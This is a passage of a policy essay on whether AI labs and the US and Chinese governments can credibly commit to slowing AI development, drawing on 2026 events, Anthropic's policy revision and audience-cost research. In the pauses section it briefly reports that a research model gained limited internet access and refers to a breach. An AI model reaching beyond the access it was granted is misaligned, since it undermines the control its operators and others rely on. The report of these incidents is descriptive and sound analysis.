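Evaluators could be more valuable later. In June Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, but nobody had a way to verify it. Evaluators inside each lab could do part of the verification, since they would see training as well as finished models. A company would have to let them tell its competitors whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, and it might regard that information as a trade secret. If the agreement included China, evaluators would also have to work inside Chinese labs.

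Amodei thinks one company's good practices often spread to others through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

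Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, even as it encourages them to adopt better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate. He also worries that recruits may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies. Amodei's evidence is his own experience as an employer, and neither essay measures how much a competitor changed its practices or its speed.

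### What the two governments agreed

The employees had asked for an international effort, and the United States and China took small steps towards cooperation that autumn. On 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about serious incidents. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But the Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, still used the term AI.

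The two sides also left more important details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

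The governments had planned to hold their next exchange by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the talks. He also said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether officials also held the planned exchange.

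The day after the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not launch major military action by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

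AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. If he is right, each country has its own reasons to keep people involved, whatever the other does, so the promise is easy to believe but changes little. If automated weapons could win a war by reacting faster than people can, the promise would matter much more but would be harder to believe, because Aumann's objection would apply. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

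The companies' statements may have made it easier for the two governments to talk about AI, but there is little evidence that they did. The incident channel deals with accidents, so the July breach is a more obvious reason for it than a call to slow down. Bessent was already working on it the weekend before the summit. CBS News reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests a wider effort to avoid misunderstandings. The employees had wanted tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Sharing test methods could help with that, but neither government has said pace is on the agenda.

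### Pauses and releases

OpenAI's pauses were the clearest acts of restraint in these months. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. It explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that one of its research models had gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

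OpenAI's September pause began eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, but the company gave the security failure as its reason. It had also paused training after the July breach, well before the essay. A company whose models may break into other companies' systems has good reason to stop whatever its competitors do, because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. Altman's endorsement may have made it more embarrassing to continue, but OpenAI would probably have paused without it.

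The pauses show that the common claim that no lab can slow down alone is too broad. If OpenAI led its nearest competitor by four months, an eleven-day pause would use up less than a tenth of its lead. If it led by one month, the same pause would use up more than a third. A lab can therefore stop briefly to fix a particular problem without losing its lead, especially when it is well ahead. A six-month pause would be longer than either lead.

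Other companies kept releasing models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, reported that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth release in seven weeks. The table lists OpenAI's pauses and some of the main releases that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
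| 23 October | Moonshot | Released Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Had opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Released Gemini 4 Neon |

None of these releases broke a promise made on 12 September. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and Hassabis had only endorsed a direction. The companies may have done much of the training before that date. The releases are therefore weak evidence about what the companies decided afterwards, though they rule out a general halt.

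To detect a more modest slowdown, an outsider would have to know what the companies had planned. The November release of Fable 5.2 would be a sign of restraint if Anthropic had meant to release it in mid-October and then spent three more weeks on safety tests, but a sign of haste if it had planned to wait until December. Outside evaluators could help if companies let them compare planned and actual release dates and publish the result.

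It is just as hard to show that the statements made competitors speed up. Google's series of releases began around the end of OpenAI's September pause, but eleven days is very little time to develop a new model in response, so Google had probably planned the series long before.

The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, although the previous model had scored only 33 percent. Then, in November, Moonshot let anyone download the model. A company that gives its models away has its own reasons to worry about misuse, so the decision about training material is not good evidence that Moonshot was responding to the Americans.

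In November, two months after the heads of four labs had agreed on the need for a slower pace, Amodei still thought it would take a law to bring one about. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had taken what he called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", which makes the joint pause that Anthropic discussed in June look less likely.

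## What speakers lose, and whether publicity helps

In June, Anthropic made a statement about joining a verifiable pause, and in November Amodei called a pause undesirable. The two statements are consistent, because a company can dislike a pause and still join one. But anyone who remembered the first had reason to be puzzled by the second, and Anthropic needed to explain how they fit together. Speakers face burdens like this whether or not the rival responds.

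### Four costs of speaking

Speakers lose credibility when they drop a promise or give a warning that seems false, and an accurate warning can seem false for years. Suppose a scientist correctly warns every January that there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that year. A listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the scientist is right and that there is no danger. After five years without a disaster, the listener should put the chance that the scientist is right at 37 percent, and after ten years at 26 percent. Listeners who remember the warning but forget the odds will judge the scientist more harshly. A warning can also hurt the speaker's credibility if it leads people to remove the danger, because the disaster then doesn't happen.

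Speakers also face charges of hypocrisy or self-interest, even when they have broken no promise. Fudan University's analysts could contrast Anthropic's new models with its June statement, but they would have had no statement to cite against a competitor that released the same models without ever calling for restraint.

Third, speakers can lose access to decision-makers. Officials may stop consulting someone who criticises them in public, and a company that the White House had left out of its meetings in August and September 2026 would have had less influence on their outcome. This loss is hard to document, because officials rarely announce whom they have stopped consulting. It is probably greatest for advisers, who have little influence except through conversations with officials.

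Finally, a company loses few sales by calling for restraint, but it may lose many by practising it, since customers can move to whoever has the better model. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (February 2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei had admitted Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits. But talk of safety may also attract customers and recruits who want a careful company, which is one reason critics suspect it is marketing.

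### Honesty as an investment

In Fearon's account of tying hands, leaders keep their word because an audience at home would punish them for breaking it. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, gave a different reason that holds even if nobody at home is listening. Sartori treats diplomacy as cheap talk in an endlessly repeated game in which states' situations change over time. A state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. Diplomats therefore have a reason to be honest now, so that others will believe them later. Trager (2011), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, lists this among several ways that even private talk can inform an adversary.

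This works only if the speaker is patient, and the stag hunt table shows how patient. Suppose a government wants joint restraint in half of all rounds and is already committed to racing in the other half. Only the government knows which kind of round it is in. Its rival will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure the government will too. If the rival cannot believe what the government says, it always races, and the government gets 2 a round. A government that always tells the truth gets 4 when it wants restraint and 2 when it does not, an average of 3, so its credibility is worth 1 a round.

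Now suppose the government means to race but promises restraint. The rival believes it and holds back, so the government gets 3 instead of 2. The rival then discovers the lie and never believes the government again. Lying gains the government 1 now and loses it an average of 1 in every later round. Honesty is better if the government expects at least one more round on average, which requires each round to have at least a 50 percent chance of leading to another. The threshold rises if lying gains more or the punishment is weaker.

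| Version of the game | Chance of another round needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| Rival always discovers the lie and never forgives it | 50% |
| Rival forgives after three rounds | 54% |
| Rival forgives after two rounds | 62% |
| Rival discovers only one lie in four | 80% |
| Lie gains 5 instead of 1 | 83% |
| Lie gains 20 instead of 1 | 95% |

If the rival forgives a lie after one round, the speaker would have to be certain of another round even to be indifferent between lying and being honest. A company that can hide its training runs, or a state that expects one victory to settle the contest, has little reason to protect its reputation.

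The example also assumes that the speaker who lies is the one who later suffers for it. In 1985 American officials held Khrushchev's test moratorium against Gorbachev, 24 years after Khrushchev had broken it. A leader who expects to leave office soon may care little about a successor's credibility. States do seem to remember what their rivals have done. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) reports a close statistical connection between a state's past actions and whether others later start disputes with it. But those actions concern whether the state stood firm or gave way, not whether it told the truth.

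### Do voters punish a broken promise?

Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the American president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to send troops but backed down. The United States did not fight in either version, but approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy et al., 2015). The same paper reports that 72 percent of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's inconsistency. Tomz also varied the invader's motive, power and type of government, and found the penalty across a wide range of conditions.

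However, the president who broke his word in this comparison also made a threat, which the other did not, and some people dislike threats. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the penalty for making a threat a belligerence cost. They designed an experiment to separate it from the penalty for inconsistency, and concluded that earlier studies may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. *Trade Rage* describes an extreme case, in which Americans disapproved of a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down.

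Nearly all this research concerns threats. A leader who promises restraint makes no threat, so only the penalty for inconsistency could make the promise credible. Levy and colleagues tested such a promise directly in 2014, with 2,226 people recruited online. Some read that the president had threatened to send troops, and others read that the president had said the United States would stay out. The president then either kept or broke the commitment. In some versions, a president who broke it cited new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with the change. The table shows the share of respondents who approved.

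| | Kept the commitment | Broke it | Broke it, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to send troops | 53% | 29% | 65% |
| Promised to stay out | 51% | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same final action. They found a penalty of 22 points for an empty threat (51 percent against 29) and 12 points for a broken promise to stay out (53 percent against 41).

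A president deciding whether to keep a commitment faces a slightly different comparison, because keeping it and breaking it lead to different policies. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, make a similar point about Tomz's study, which did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. The table's rows show a loss of 24 points for breaking the threat and 10 for breaking the promise. With new information, breaking the threat gains 12 points and breaking the promise loses none. A rival should therefore not rely much on the penalty for a broken promise of restraint if the speaker can easily find an excuse.

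Even the smaller penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment, conducted in the summer of 2021. Respondents again punished empty threats, but they were no less supportive of a president who had promised to stay out and then fought. The results could differ because of the period, the respondents or chance.

Trade agreements offer a closer comparison with arms control, because governments that sign them promise restraint. Chaudoin (2012) ran an experiment in which people learned that their leader had broken such an agreement. Only people with no opinion on trade policy responded to the broken promise, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted very little. If opinion on weapons works the same way, committed supporters of restraint would be angry about the new weapon whether or not it broke a promise,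 and committed opponents would be pleased.

### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Studies of real crises have found even less evidence of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the hostage crisis in Iran, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen great-power crises.

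Supporters of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment will avoid making threats they may not carry out, so the largest penalties should almost never occur. To get around this, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) infers the penalties from leaders' behaviour. It chooses the audience costs for 125 countries that make a model of crises best fit the record of actual disputes. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on how well the model describes real crises.

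Snyder and Borghard instead asked what leaders were thinking at the time. They concluded that leaders avoid reckless bluffs mainly because bluffing is bad policy, and that most leaders prefer to keep their options open. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which committed it to very little. Snyder and Borghard also think that the public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches earlier words, and that authoritarian governments do not see democratic politics the way the theory assumes. The last point is a problem for any American promise to Beijing or Moscow, because a rival will not be reassured by a penalty for breaking a promise if it does not believe in that penalty.

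### Anthropic's February revision

Anthropic's experience shows how a company can leave itself a way out of a promise of restraint. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

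On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the main changes.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if protections are inadequate | Anthropic's commitment, with an escape clause | Dropped |
| Current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic's commitment | Kept, whatever competitors do |
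| Security strong enough to stop states stealing a model | Anthropic's commitment at a later stage | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| A detailed argument that risks from automated AI research are acceptable | Anthropic's commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public safety goals, and a report on overall risk every three to six months | Not required | New |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not be helping anybody if it gave up training models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.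 The same article says the change came amid threats from the US Department of Defense, so competition may not have been the only pressure on the company.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked. The first version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always kept the right to change the policy. He also accepts that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. While it lasted, Anthropic could get credit for a firm promise without being firmly committed to it.

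Version 3.0 also contains commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. In effect, the company replaced a mostly unconditional promise with a conditional one. Its June statement about a verifiable pause was therefore consistent with the February policy, but not with what many people thought the company had promised in 2023.

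The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and saying that one had could have triggered expensive protections or a pause. A penalty for breaking a promise can have this effect whenever the speaker also decides whether the promise applies. Dropping the pledge made it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model was dangerous, but also easier to release the model anyway.

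### What did the change cost Anthropic?

Critics used the revision against the company within months. *Futurism*, a technology news site, suggested that Anthropic might be following its rivals' path. After the June statement, an investors' news service argued in *Anthropic's Pause Proposal Questioned After February Policy Reversal and Trillion-Dollar IPO Plans* (2026) that the company's call for a pause lacked credibility. It cited the February change and Anthropic's filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars.

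The February change is the better of these two arguments, because it shows that Anthropic will revise a safety commitment when keeping it starts to hurt the company. The share sale shows only that Anthropic wants to raise money, which it would want whether or not it was sincere about a pause. But the sale would also bring in shareholders who expect rapid growth. They might well punish Anthropic for pausing, and are unlikely to complain if it breaks a promise to slow down.

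It is much harder to say what Anthropic lost in customers, staff or money because of the revision. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments, but neither they nor the investors' news service measured a loss. The value in the June filing doesn't show whether there was one, because nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic had kept its pledge. Better evidence would be a change in resignations, rejected job offers or cancelled contracts after 24 February, compared with the same figures at other labs.

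Williams and Freund's reaction suggests why the penalty might be small. They disliked the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause, but came to see it more favourably after studying the company's reasons and its new reports. Respondents in the survey by Levy and colleagues were similarly forgiving when the president gave a reason. Williams and Freund had also never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they had less trust to lose.

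Some of the loss may fall on other people. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. By July Anthropic had revised its policy four more times. A rival cannot plan around a promise that may change within weeks, though frequent revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field. A law would be harder to revise, and Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in separate documents.

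### Peace traps and conflict traps

A public promise is harder to abandon than a private one, but people are also less likely to forget it if it fails. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies this trade-off in a version of the stag hunt that continues across generations. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of another, and each chooses peace or conflict. Each gets 1 if both choose peace and 0 if both choose conflict. Bad groups always choose conflict, while normal groups prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it too.

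People remember only whether the other side seemed to choose conflict when they themselves were young, and this memory is sometimes wrong. Someone who remembers conflict is tempted to strike first, which gives the next generation the same kind of memory. The older person can try to break the cycle by sending a reassurance, at some loss to themselves, before the two sides choose.

A numerical example consistent with the model shows how much a private reassurance can reduce conflict. Suppose that choosing conflict against a peaceful opponent gives a payoff of 0.5, and choosing peace against a hostile one gives −1.5. A normal person then chooses peace only if the other side is at least 75 percent likely to do the same. Suppose also that an alarmed person sees a 40 percent chance that the other group is bad, and that sending a reassurance lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3. Bad groups sometimes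 send reassurances too, which keeps a normal listener exactly at the 75 percent threshold, and the listener responds peacefully 80 percent of the time. If alarmed people send a reassurance 60 percent of the time, the chance of conflict between two normal groups falls from 100 percent to 52 percent.

Suppose some reassurances leak, and everyone later learns whether peace or conflict followed. After one public success, both groups can settle into permanent peace, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a peace trap. This is reasonable because bad groups never choose peace, so a success proves both groups are normal. After a public failure, both may settle into permanent conflict. A failure proves much less, since normal groups also fight when afraid, but each side's distrust then justifies the other's. Either outcome is possible however small the chance of a leak.

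In the example, an attempt between two normal groups succeeds 80 percent of the time. If everyone treats the first public attempt as decisive, that attempt has an 80 percent chance of bringing lasting peace and a 20 percent chance of bringing lasting conflict. Over the long run, two normal groups would do better with publicity if private contacts would keep the peace less than 80 percent of the time, and worse if they would keep it more often.

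Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where the public or its institutions can be relied on to build on a first success, and private channels elsewhere. Their argument that publicity makes existing conflicts last longer is less convincing. It depends on a case in which the sender gives up so little by offering reassurance that it fights afterward, yet a normal listener sometimes responds peacefully, which a listener who understood the sender's plan would not do.

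Real audiences are also less rigid than those in the model, so a public failure can do lasting damage without making agreement impossible. Two years after Khrushchev broke his test moratorium, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to ban all tests except underground ones. No lab paused after the 2023 letter, but the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace in 2026.

### Quiet words or public ones

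A rival can give way more easily in private, because a government that accepts a public demand may look weak to its own people. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite Kurizaki's argument that private diplomacy can work better for this reason. Gorbachev's aides had the same worry when he answered Bush in 1991. In private, a speaker can also admit doubts, share details that would help an attacker if published, and keep its access to the people who decide. Ding's confidential reports would let a lab warn defenders without alerting a competitor.

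Private statements can also be more credible than public ones. Katagiri and Min's study of documents from the Berlin Crisis, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite, found that elites often thought they were. A leader speaking in public may be trying to impress voters or allies, so a rival has one more reason to discount what the leader says.

But private assurances do not create common knowledge, and this matters more as the number of parties grows. Suppose four labs would each slow down if they expected the other three to do so. They would need twelve private assurances for each lab to reassure every other. Even then, no lab would know what the other three had told one another, so it may still fear that one of them will back out. Four public statements would at least remove any doubt about what each lab had said.

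It is also easier to lie in private. A company could promise its competitors that it will slow down while promising its investors that it will not, and the two groups might never compare notes. If rivals discover only one lie in four, as in the earlier example, a speaker needs to be much more patient to stay honest. Supporters of restraint in the rival's country can't use a secret offer, whereas members of Congress could write the public Soviet halt to anti-satellite tests into American law. Companies that privately agreed to hold back their products would also look very much like a cartel to an antitrust court.

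Speakers can combine the two channels by settling the details with the rival in private and then announcing the result together. The private stage lets each side refuse without embarrassment, and the joint announcement creates common knowledge. This requires a rival that is willing to negotiate. Advance notice alone is not enough, and it had very different results when Reagan received it in 1985 and Gorbachev in 1991. A government can try the private channel first and go public if that fails, but it cannot withdraw a public demand and expect the rival to forget it. Campaigners often cannot start in private because the officials they want to persuade will not meet them.
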